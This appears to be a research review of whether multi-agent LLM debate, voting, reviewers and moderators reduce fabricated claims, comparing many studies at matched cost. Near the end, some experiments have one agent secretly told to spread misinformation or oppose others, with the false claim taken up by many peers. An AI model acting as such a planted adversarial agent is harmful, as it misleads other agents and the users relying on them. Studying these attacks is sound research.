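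The case for mixing backbones goes back to ReConcile, an early system in which models from different families held a round-table discussion. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of this work that mixing models gave ReConcile its largest gain, while debate among copies of one model was not effective. *WISE* (2025), which proposes a rival method, retested ReConcile with newer models and found that it improved on GPT-4.1's accuracy by roughly 2%.

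ReConcile combines mixing with discussion. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) tested mixing alone in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, counting votes across models that never saw one another's answers. They drew teams from 15 open models, gave each team about 40 samples per question, and compared the team with each member generating all the samples alone. Among 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models, mixing raised accuracy by an average of 1.3% over the best member and 3.7% over the median member. It beat the best member in 92% of these teams. The best member is a demanding standard because a designer often won't know in advance which model is best.

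These gains are real but small, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, help explain why. They had pairs of models judge the same fixed claims. If the two wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

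The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers, called probes, to read the models' judgements from their internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

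In the three-agent formula, *c* is the correlation between any two agents' errors. With *p* = 0.3, the same drop in *c* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the survival rate only from 24.6% to 23.8%. Using a weaker model can easily cancel this gain. Two models that each accept 30% of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.36, will both accept 16.6% of them. Replacing one with a model from another family that accepts 40% raises this figure to 17.8%, even if the correlation falls to 0.26.

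*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reports a similar result for written answers. Combining Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B lowered the correlation between correct answers by 0.175 but raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

Simhi and colleagues found little overlap between two models' errors, which seems more encouraging, but their result covers only facts that both models had learned. Using different models for the agents should help much less when none of them has learned the fact and all are prone to the same plausible wrong answer.

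### Panels against single models at equal cost

A panel makes more calls than a single agent, and a debate also makes its agents read one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many independent samples would use as many tokens as a debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds:

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *r* is the fraction of a sample's tokens that make up the written answer, and each agent rereads only the previous round. For three agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, the result is nine, so the fair comparison is a vote over nine samples.

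The matched-budget comparisons below measure the accuracy of final answers and don't count fabricated claims. A vote usually compares only an option letter, a number or a short phrase. If seven of nine samples recommend metformin, the system might return any one of the seven, and its explanation might include a figure, such as 12%, that the vote didn't compare. If that figure were fabricated, a moderator that removed it would reduce fabrication without changing the score for the recommendation. A panel that is less accurate than self-consistency could therefore fabricate either less or more.

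*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave an early warning about comparing methods that use different numbers of responses. On GSM8K, a single GPT-3.5 answer was right 76.7% of the time, and a two-round debate among three copies reached 83.0%. But the debate used nine responses, and a plain vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. A vote over only three reached 82.5%, so voting achieved most of debate's apparent gain with a third of the responses.

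*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found similar results with 23 small models. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on common-sense questions. Compared with a vote over nine samples, its advantage disappeared on GSM8K and general knowledge, and it scored 2.3 points lower on common-sense questions. Debate generated about as many tokens as voting but used 3.4 times as many in total, because the agents kept rereading the transcript.

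Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set an equal cap on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. The questions required several facts about the world. One of their systems resembles a specialist panel: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic work in parallel, and an aggregator combines their outputs. Another, the ensemble, has several agents answer independently and a judge pick the best answer. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the accuracies were:

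| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the results at 100 tokens because that is too few for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens the single agent was clearly ahead, and at 10,000 the systems were nearly level. The agents with roles beat the ensemble by almost five points at 1,000 tokens but by only 0.3 at 10,000, so their advantage over plain repetition seems to fade when each agent has more tokens for reasoning. The ensemble also used more randomness and depended on its judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of roles.

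There were exceptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, debate beat the standard single agent at every budget, for example by 45.8% to 42.8% at 10,000 tokens. The systems also didn't have to use their full budget, and single agents generally used fewer thinking tokens than the groups, which makes their results more impressive.

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect this. If *C* is everything a single agent can see, *Y* is the right answer and *M* is the set of messages that the agents write from *C*, then

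I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer, but they can't add any. An ideal reader of *C* would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a chain of agents did better than a single one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result and notes that it doesn't rank debate against voting at equal cost, because both spend extra computation on getting more out of the same information.

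In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) report the best matched-budget result for groups of agents. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and matched the methods by estimated computing time. A single answer scored 64.3%, self-consistency 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%. In mixture-of-agents, successive layers of agents read several drafts and write combined answers.

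Debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points, or 13 questions, and each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. Each score is also the best of several configurations, which favours methods with more settings to adjust. The 2.7-point lead for mixture-of-agents is harder to dismiss, partly because Wunderlich and colleagues saw similar patterns in related configurations. All its agents were copies of one model, so differences between models can't explain the gain.

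The quality of the drafts mattered much more than the quality of the final writer. When Wunderlich and colleagues replaced the mixture's final writer with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 69.6%. When they kept the large model as the final writer but used the small one for the drafts, accuracy fell to 52.9%, well below that of a single answer from the large model. A designer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to spend it on a stronger backbone model than on more agents.

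Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined these results with others in an audit of nine studies. Across 474 comparisons with voting or a matched budget, groups of agents scored 4.2 points lower on average and did no better in 74% of cases. The average difference was negative in every study except Wunderlich and colleagues'. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so the overall average is weak evidence about the literature as a whole.

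In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of Llama-3.1-8B debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions over three rounds. They got 56.7% right, against an estimated 58.1% for voting using the same number of tokens, a difference well within the margin of error. But after the debate, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent drafts. A moderator that accepted unanimous answers would therefore have let through far more errors from the debate than from independent drafts.

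## What happens to claims when agents discuss them

In a debate, agents see one another's claims before anyone decides which to keep. If the pharmacist agent has made up the claim that 12% of patients stop taking metformin within a month, the others may challenge it or leave it out of their own answers. But they may also repeat it, which would give it the second vote that a two-vote rule requires.

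### The original experiment

Much of the belief that discussion makes answers more factual comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). In its procedure, several copies of one model answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the other answers, with an instruction to use them as additional advice in an updated response. They repeat this for a set number of rounds and usually converge on one answer. Most experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds.

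To test factuality, the researchers asked for bullet-point biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists. ChatGPT then checked whether each biography was consistent with facts about the person from Wikipedia, answering yes, no or uncertain for each fact. A single agent scored 66.0%, an agent that criticised and revised its own answer 68.3%, and the debate 73.8%. On MMLU's exam questions, the same three methods scored 63.9%, 57.7% and 71.1%.

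The biography score is a poor measure of made-up claims because it is based on a list of Wikipedia facts, not on the claims in the biography. An invented prize doesn't lower the score if no listed fact bears on it, a limitation that Du and colleagues acknowledge. They also excluded every fact on which the judge was uncertain, which probably included many that the biography never mentioned. Suppose a biography agrees with six listed facts, contradicts three and omits one. It scores six out of nine, or 67%. If the agents delete two of the false statements during the debate without replacing them, the score rises to six out of seven, or 86%, even though the biography contains no additional correct facts.

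The copies did delete claims in this way. They tended to give different details when the model was uncertain, and they often dropped those details as the debate went on. This is a benefit, but comparing the first drafts claim by claim might achieve it without discussion. Du and colleagues had no voting baseline for the biographies because the texts were hard to compare. In mathematics, where they had one, debate beat voting by 81.8% to 69.0% on arithmetic and by 85.0% to 81.0% on GSM8K. That lead mostly disappeared in later tests that gave voting as many responses as debate.

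Debate also sometimes led the copies to the right answer when all of them had started with a wrong one, which voting can't do. In other cases, the group settled on a wrong answer, and each copy confidently stated that it was correct and matched the others' answers. Assigning the roles of professor, doctor and mathematician raised the MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2%, but this gain is smaller than the margin of error of almost five points.

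### Discussion and voting separated

A debate that ends in a vote has two ingredients, and Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured them separately. They took a vote among five agents before any discussion and compared it with a vote after several rounds, in which each agent read all the others' answers. The averages cover seven benchmarks, and the rows for medicine show one of them:

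| Model and questions | Single agent | Vote before discussion | After two rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all seven | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 74.4% | 82.0% | 78.7% | 74.6% |

Voting explains most of the improvement over a single agent, and longer discussions usually lowered scores. Qwen's lower average with debate comes almost entirely from arithmetic, where it scored 99% with voting and 76% after two rounds of debate. Without arithmetic, Qwen scores about 73% with either method, while Llama still scores 2.5 points higher with voting than with debate.

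Choi and colleagues also tried a centralised version, in which one agent combined the others' answers in each round, more like a panel moderator. With Llama, accuracy on the medical questions was 69.5% after two rounds and 58.5% after five, well below that of a single agent. With Qwen, it stayed above 81%. The same arrangement can therefore help one model and badly hurt another of similar size.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes earlier results for groups of models as mixed, with typical gains over a single model ranging from a few percentage points to about 10–15%. One comparison it cites found that voting improved performance by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while requiring consensus improved it by 2.8% on knowledge tasks. It also cites Kaushal and Singh, who found that a best-single-answer baseline far outperformed every discussion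 method they tried. They measured win rate, not how many claims in each answer were invented.

### Why discussion might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for these results. In their model, each agent spreads a certain amount of weight over the possible answers and picks an answer with probability equal to its share of the weight. After reading the group's answers, the agent adds one unit of weight to an answer each time it appears. If the agent had weight *a* on the right answer and *A* in total, and *c* of the *n* answers it reads are right, its new chance of answering correctly is

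*p*′ = (*a* + *c*) / (*A* + *n*)

Suppose all the agents start with the same chance *p* of being right. Then *a* = *pA*, the expected value of *c* is *np*, and the expected value of *p*′ is (*pA* + *np*)/(*A* + *n*), which equals *p*. For example, an agent with six of its ten units on the right answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it reads five answers, three will be right on average, which leaves its chance at 9/15, still 60%. Four right answers would raise its chance to 67% and two would lower it to 53%, but these changes cancel out over many questions. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

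The result depends on agents treating each answer as a vote and ignoring the argument for it. The model also assumes a fixed set of possible answers and agents with the same starting beliefs. If LLMs recognise facts more easily than they recall them, as Calderon and colleagues' results suggest, a right answer should attract more agents than a wrong one, and discussion would help. If wrong answers sound more confident, discussion could do harm. Choi and colleagues got better results from debate by giving correct answers more influence.

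Voting works differently in the same model because it magnifies a lead that already exists. If the right answer is the most likely of *K* options and leads the next by Δ, a vote among *N* agents picks it with probability at least

1 − exp(−*N*(Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²)

provided that *N* is greater than *K*/Δ². With four options and a lead of 30 percentage points, that means at least 45 agents, so this bound guarantees nothing for a panel of three. If a common misconception is the most likely answer, a vote magnifies the misconception instead.

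### Reading other agents or revising alone

Debate gives an agent a second chance to answer as well as new material to read. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the two. Teams of ten identical agents without roles answered over three rounds. In the debate, each agent read the other nine agents' reasoning and answers before revising. In a second condition the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, and in a third they saw only their own previous answer. All the teams finished with a vote. On hard exam questions in subjects such as physics, formal logic and accounting, the results were:

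| Model | Read the other agents | Read unrelated reasoning | Revised alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Agents using Qwen and Ministral did significantly worse when they debated than when they revised alone, while the difference with Llama could be chance. On difficult mathematics problems, Ministral agents scored 20.7% when debating and 48.3% when revising alone. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens. The isolated agents voted too, so their success doesn't prove that rereading one's own answer corrects it.

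Qwen agents answering the exam questions abandoned a right answer 12.9% of the time after reading the other agents' responses, and corrected a wrong one 18.9% of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this pattern constructive, but the first rate applies to more agents because more start out right than wrong. If 60 of 100 agents start out right, about eight of them will abandon the right answer and about eight of the other 40 will correct theirs. The number of right answers therefore barely changes, which is close to what the martingale model predicts.

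Debate reliably produced agreement. At the end, 90.1% of Qwen's agents on average gave the same answer, compared with 81.7% when they revised alone. Agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time, whether or not it was right. With Llama, at least one agent had the right answer on 69.3% of the questions, but the team got only 45.0% right. That gap overstates how much knowledge the teams discarded, because when ten agents choose among four options, at least one will often be right by luck.

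The models were small, and the questions mostly tested reasoning. The experiment also deliberately left out roles, so a team with a designated critic might do better. But the result weakens the case for discussion by itself, since the other agents' arguments helped Qwen no more than arguments about different problems did.

### Following a claim from agent to agent

Final scores don't show whether agents correct a false claim, tone it down or delete it. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) tracked individual claims through a chain of three models. Each model saw the question and everything written so far, then wrote a new version of the answer. The topics ranged from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Claims in a chain can be corrected, toned down or deleted just as they can in a debate, although no agent can reply to a later one.

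| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Hallucination preserved | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Hallucination weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Hallucination amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Otherwise transformed | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Agents corrected hallucinations far more often than they amplified them. In three-model chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines similarity to reference facts with an LLM judge's assessment, so it is not the share of claims that are false. Factual accuracy was measured separately and fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

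Much of the drop in hallucination seems to come from a change of model. The last answer's average score matches Llama-3-70B's overall average to six decimal places, which suggests that Llama always came last in the main experiment. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains ending with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338.

The chains ending with GPT-5.3 give a fairer idea of what revision does. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 in the main experiment, where it apparently wrote the first draft, and about a fifth lower when it worked from two earlier answers. Its factual accuracy was about 79% in both positions. Revision therefore removed or softened some unsupported claims without making the answers more accurate overall.

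True claims can disappear in the same way. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave agents facts about moral dilemmas and news stories and counted how many survived three rounds of discussion. Each agent began with some of the facts and an assigned view. The researchers called a fact critical if leaving it out could change how someone judged the issue. By the end, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts were missing from every agent's answer, depending on the model, the topic and which agents could read which others.

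Some of that loss would have happened without any discussion, because models leave things out each time they rewrite an answer. When GPT-4.1 agents wrote about news stories for three rounds without reading one another's answers, they lost 19.2% of the critical facts. When they did read one another's answers, they lost 67.8%. The facts that survived were more general than the ones that disappeared, so precise figures are likely to be lost whether they are false, like the 12%, or true.

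Telling agents to be stubborn kept their opinions further apart but had little effect on how many facts they retained. Mixing models also helped little. A group that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts in news stories. Groups using only one of these models kept 32.2%, 64.8% and 71.5% respectively, an average of 56.2%. The mixed group therefore did only 3.6 points better than that average, and worse than Gemini or Qwen alone.

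Wan and colleagues also planted a false claim by giving one GPT-4.1 agent an opposing view and misinformation about a news story, while the others received true but incomplete facts. After the discussion, 37.4% of the other agents included the misinformation in their own conclusions. Only 12.6% of the groups that picked it up early had dropped it by the end. Yet GPT-4.1 spotted all the false claims when it had the full article. Members of a closed-book panel may likewise have no fact that contradicts the pharmacist's 12%. The experiment is a severe test, however, because the misinformed agent also had instructions to argue the other side.

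Losing facts can affect the final judgement too. Researchers chose moral dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly with the full story, and the group reached the wrong verdict 19.2% of the time. The group could only match the single model or do worse on these cases, so this figure doesn't prove that groups are worse overall.

### Agreement that nobody has checked

Medical panels with specialist roles show some of the same problems. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six such systems on 14,400 cases, some with images. An LLM auditor checked the agents' messages at each stage for ten kinds of failure.

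In 16.6% of cases, an agent made a claim that the case's text or image did not support. In one, the agent picked the right option at first but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp, and the later discussion built on the mistake. Such errors tended to appear in the first reading of a case and persist, because later agents worked from the earlier description instead of checking the original.

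The auditor also found that agents repeated their initial views in 98.4% of cases. This is weak evidence of harm, because one repetition was enough for a case to count and the repeated view could be correct. Two other results are more worrying for a panel that relies on roles. In 42.7% of cases, an agent failed to show the specialist knowledge its role called for. In 28.8%, the system gave weight to an agent's title instead of evidence. This deference occurred in 35.3% of first attempts to combine the agents' views and 68.8% of third attempts. Part of the rise may be because agents disagreed most on the cases that went to a third attempt.

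Groups overrode a correct minority, the clearest example of discussion doing harm, in only 5.1% of cases. All these rates are probably somewhat too high, since medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 positive findings they checked from the auditor. The panels were more accurate than a single model in some settings, but less accurate in many where the single model was already strong.

An agent's stated agreement is also a poor guide to whether it has changed its answer. In Qian's debates on opinion questions, hostile instructions sharply reduced the agreement that models reported but rarely changed their final answers. In a further test, Qian secretly told one model to oppose the message it was answering. The other model's replies then leaned towards disagreement 76.0% of the time, up from 25.7% in the ordinary debate, but it changed its chosen option in only 7.7% of cases, against 6.4% without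 the forced opposition. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, did become less attached to its earlier reasoning, rating its own previous statement 5.54 out of 7 after reading the opposing argument and 6.76 after reading neutral filler. A hostile critic may therefore get the pharmacist to qualify its statement about metformin without getting it to withdraw the figure.

The main exception was when a model strongly agreed with a challenge to its view. It then switched options in 55% of cases in groups that mixed model families and in every case in the other groups. Each of these results is based on 20 cases or fewer. Because the tone of the replies is misleading, comparing the agents' answers before and after the criticism is a better way to tell whether a critic had any effect.

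These stable answers seem to contradict the conformity that Bertalanič and Fortuna found. Qian used newer models and 50 questions with no right answer, and each model replied to one other at a time. Bertalanič and Fortuna used small models and factual and mathematical questions, and each agent saw nine other answers at once. Any of these differences could explain the contrast. Models may also be less likely to change an opinion than a fact they recall poorly.

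### When discussion helps

Discussion has its best results on problems whose solutions an agent can check by reasoning, and even there the order of the answers matters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, ran a single round of debate among ten agents and changed only the order in which the agents' answers appeared. The agents had no job titles, and "role" in this experiment means the position of an agent with a particular answer. The researchers compared ordinary debate with a version that put agents with correct answers last. Since a real system doesn't know which answers are correct, they also tested a practical version that put the most widely shared answer last. The results for four of the nine models on logic puzzles were:

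| Model | Self-consistency | Ordinary debate | Most shared answer last | Correct answers last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.4% | 87.2% | 89.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% | 70.4% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% | 89.6% |

Ordinary debate did clearly better than self-consistency with two of these models and clearly worse with the other two. Putting correct answers last helped all four, by up to 23 points. The practical version achieved only part of that gain and still did worse than self-consistency with the last two models in the table.

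Later answers had more influence whether or not they were right. In a test on three questions, Zhang and colleagues listed 40 agents with correct answers, then added agents with wrong answers after them. About 20 wrong answers were enough to swing the outcome by 50%. A panel that always lists the pharmacist last may therefore give extra weight to anything the pharmacist makes up. Putting the most shared answer last is also risky, because a common misconception would then have both the most supporters and the most influential position.

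Du and colleagues found that agents generally agreed quickly, and that prompts encouraging them to keep their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. In their arithmetic tests, extra rounds helped up to about four and made little difference after that. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, five rounds were usually worse than two, so designers should test how many rounds work best.

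Qian suggests giving agents different information, environments or tools, since models that share the same context have little new information to exchange. The suggestion is plausible but untested in that study, and Wan and colleagues' results show that it isn't enough by itself. Their agents started with different facts, but many of those facts were lost in the discussion. Among other remedies, they propose a shared record of the evidence that stays available throughout the debate.

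In a closed-book panel, such a record could be the agents' first drafts. A moderator that sees these drafts with the final answers could notice that the 12% began with one agent and that the others merely repeated it. It could also recover a correct warning that the discussion had dropped.

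## Reviewers, auditors and moderators who decide which claims survive

Most panels end with an agent that decides what the user will see. The clinical panel's moderator decides by counting votes. A reviewer instead judges each claim and keeps, drops or rewrites it. To catch the pharmacist's made-up 12%, the reviewer has to notice that nothing supports the figure. It can then drop the figure, but it can correct it only if it knows the right one.

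### Finding an error and repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models can find reasoning errors and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first mistaken step in each solution, if there was one. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none only 52.9% of the time.

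Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake and had it redo the solution from that step. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, while restarting from a random step corrected 5% to 22%. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle is finding mistakes.

Some solutions reached the right answer despite a mistaken step, and redoing them spoiled up to 11% of the right answers. Whether review helps therefore depends on how good the drafts are. If a share *a* of drafts is right, and review repairs a fraction *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction *s* of the right ones, the new accuracy is

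*a*′ = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r* − *as*

Review improves accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy, *a*, is below *r*/(*r* + *s*), where *r* is the share of wrong answers that review corrects and *s* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. On a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, *r* was 43.9% and *s* was 6.7%, so the break-even point is about 87%. Review at these rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. These figures are rough because *s* was estimated from only 45 right answers.

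Models still had difficulty finding errors in later tests. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first error in a mathematics solution even when given a correct one for comparison. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested older models on their own wrong answers to grade-school problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of them as wrong but corrected only 26.8% when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, presumably often by solving the problem again. Since Li tested detection only on wrong answers, a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100% on detection.

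A wrong diagnosis can also hinder correction. When Li added each model's own guess about where the error was, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell to 15.5% and Haiku's to 12.8%. DeepSeek's rate rose, but it had only 30 errors to correct.

The strongest current models have the same trouble with finished code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each review 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the other three were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the right code. Given right and wrong code for the same task, the models told them apart in only 4% to 19% of pairs.

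The models did better at repair, fixing a third to a half of their failures in one round when told only that their code had failed verification. For the two models that received repeated rejections, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of rejection without a reason. But these rejections came from hidden tests that checked for the correct behaviour, and a closed-book panel has no equivalent for the 12%.

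A separate reviewer reads the draft as someone else's text, an advantage seen in Chen and colleagues' tests with planted errors. But in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), adding "Wait" after a model's own error also prompted it to correct itself, so part of this advantage may not require a second agent.

### A good solver can be a bad reviewer

A designer might choose as reviewer the model that answers most questions correctly on its own. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, show why this can fail. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each got 803 right when working alone. Both then reviewed drafts by Haiku 5.5, and the reviewer's answer became the final one:

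| Reviewer | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts spoiled | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 786 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |

Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than the drafting model, yet its reviews lowered the score. Choosing a procedure by the accuracy of its final answers, rather than by the reviewer's accuracy when working alone, raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points across four drafting models. For two of those models, this meant keeping the drafts without review. The questions came from a set chosen to produce disagreement between models, so the effect may be smaller on ordinary questions.

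Bui and Mai also gave one small model three different reviewing instructions and had it check 512 numerical reports, of which 154 were right. When told to redo the calculation, the model corrected 79 reports and made 65 correct ones wrong, compared with 49 and 35 when told to check the definition of the requested statistic. Both instructions left 168 reports right, a net gain of 14, though the model intervened more often under the first.

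### The artist who does not exist

An early experiment on fabrication gave much more favourable results. In *Good Parenting is all you need*, Kwartler, Berman and Aqrawi (2024) asked models to write a blog about Flipfloppidy, a Danish artist invented for the study. A second agent reviewed the text for hallucinations, and the writer could then revise it. The researchers ran all 49 writer-reviewer combinations of seven models 100 times each, for 4,900 runs in total.

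Llama3-70b identified the hallucination in 98% of cases and corrected its text in 86%. The stronger models revised 85% to 100% of their texts after feedback. Mixtral identified only 55% and corrected 46%, while Gemma identified none in several combinations.

An invented subject makes the reviewer's job easy. Nearly every claim about Flipfloppidy is false, so a reviewer that objects to everything gets a perfect score. The test didn't include a real artist for comparison, so it couldn't show how often reviewers object to true statements. The name is also odd enough to arouse suspicion, and a reviewer can object just because it doesn't recognise it. By contrast, the claim about metformin concerns a real drug that some patients do stop taking, so nothing about it looks strange except perhaps the precision of the figure.

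The revisions also had different results. In one example, Gemma acknowledged the mistake but left most of the text unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo kept writing about Flipfloppidy and presented the result as fiction. GPT-4o wrote about Asger Jorn, a real Danish artist whom the user hadn't asked about. Dropping the subject removes the fabrication, but a reviewer of a clinical answer usually has to keep the true claims around a false one.

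### A tribunal with fixed evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues tested a fuller reviewing procedure, called a Tribunal, on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. For each claim, every system read the same evidence, usually eight passages, and could not search for more. The evidence mixed the fact-checkers' notes on that claim with notes on other claims. Each system had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient.

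One claim was that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the packet contained three figures of between 8.2% and 10.9%. The Tribunal handles such a claim in four steps:

1. An advocate proposes findings for or against the claim, and a challenger separately looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Both must quote the packet.
2. Ordinary code checks that each quotation appears in the passage cited.
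3. An auditor reads the quotations without knowing who proposed them or which side they were meant to support. It states what each one establishes.
4. The code admits a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's, then derives the verdict from the admitted findings. If it admits none, the Tribunal abstains.

A certificate consists of a decided verdict and the quotations that support it. In the Kenyan case, the auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but the code blocked the finding because the claim didn't specify a period. Every version of the Tribunal abstained, but three single models correctly refuted the claim from the same packet.

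The main comparison used Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters (9B) in every role. The Tribunal's abstentions counted as verdicts of insufficient evidence, which was the correct verdict for 45 of the claims.

| System | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Claims decided | Correct when it decided | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| Vote of five by that judge | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
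| Tribunal alone | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |
| Judge, with certificates replacing its verdicts | 195 | not reported | not reported | about 21,000 |

The Tribunal did worse than the single judge because it abstained too often, rather than because it decided badly. It abstained on 132 claims, and the judge was right about 63 of them. The Tribunal was also right about none of the 45 claims with conflicting evidence, because a verdict of conflicting evidence required the auditor to accept findings on both sides.

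The Tribunal did better as a check on the judge, whose verdict stood unless the Tribunal issued a certificate. The certificates corrected 16 verdicts and made seven correct ones wrong, a gain of three percentage points with a margin of error that just reaches zero. Asking one model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking a vote gained 3.3 points at a similar cost, so dividing the work among roles brought no extra accuracy in this test. The Tribunal does provide quotations that a person can check.

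### The auditor's model decides the outcome

Pavlíček and colleagues also tried different models in different roles. Versions of the Tribunal with the same auditor agreed on 85% to 95% of claims, whichever models proposed the findings. Agreement fell to 72% to 75% between versions that had the same proposers but auditors of different sizes. Using Nemotron as the challenger did no visible harm, even though it was by far the weakest of the four models as a single judge.

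The auditor model's own threshold for reaching a verdict affected the result. One claim stated that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. A passage described the attack and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B model accepted the passage as support both as a judge and as an auditor. The 27B version of Qwen, as a judge, found the evidence insufficient because the names were missing, and as the auditor it caused the Tribunal to abstain.

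That strictness lowered the larger model's score. As a single judge, it got 156 verdicts right, 30 fewer than the 9B model, although it was right 81% of the time when it reached a decision. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompts with the 9B model, compressed all the models and switched off their extended reasoning, so the result doesn't prove that smaller models are better judges in general.

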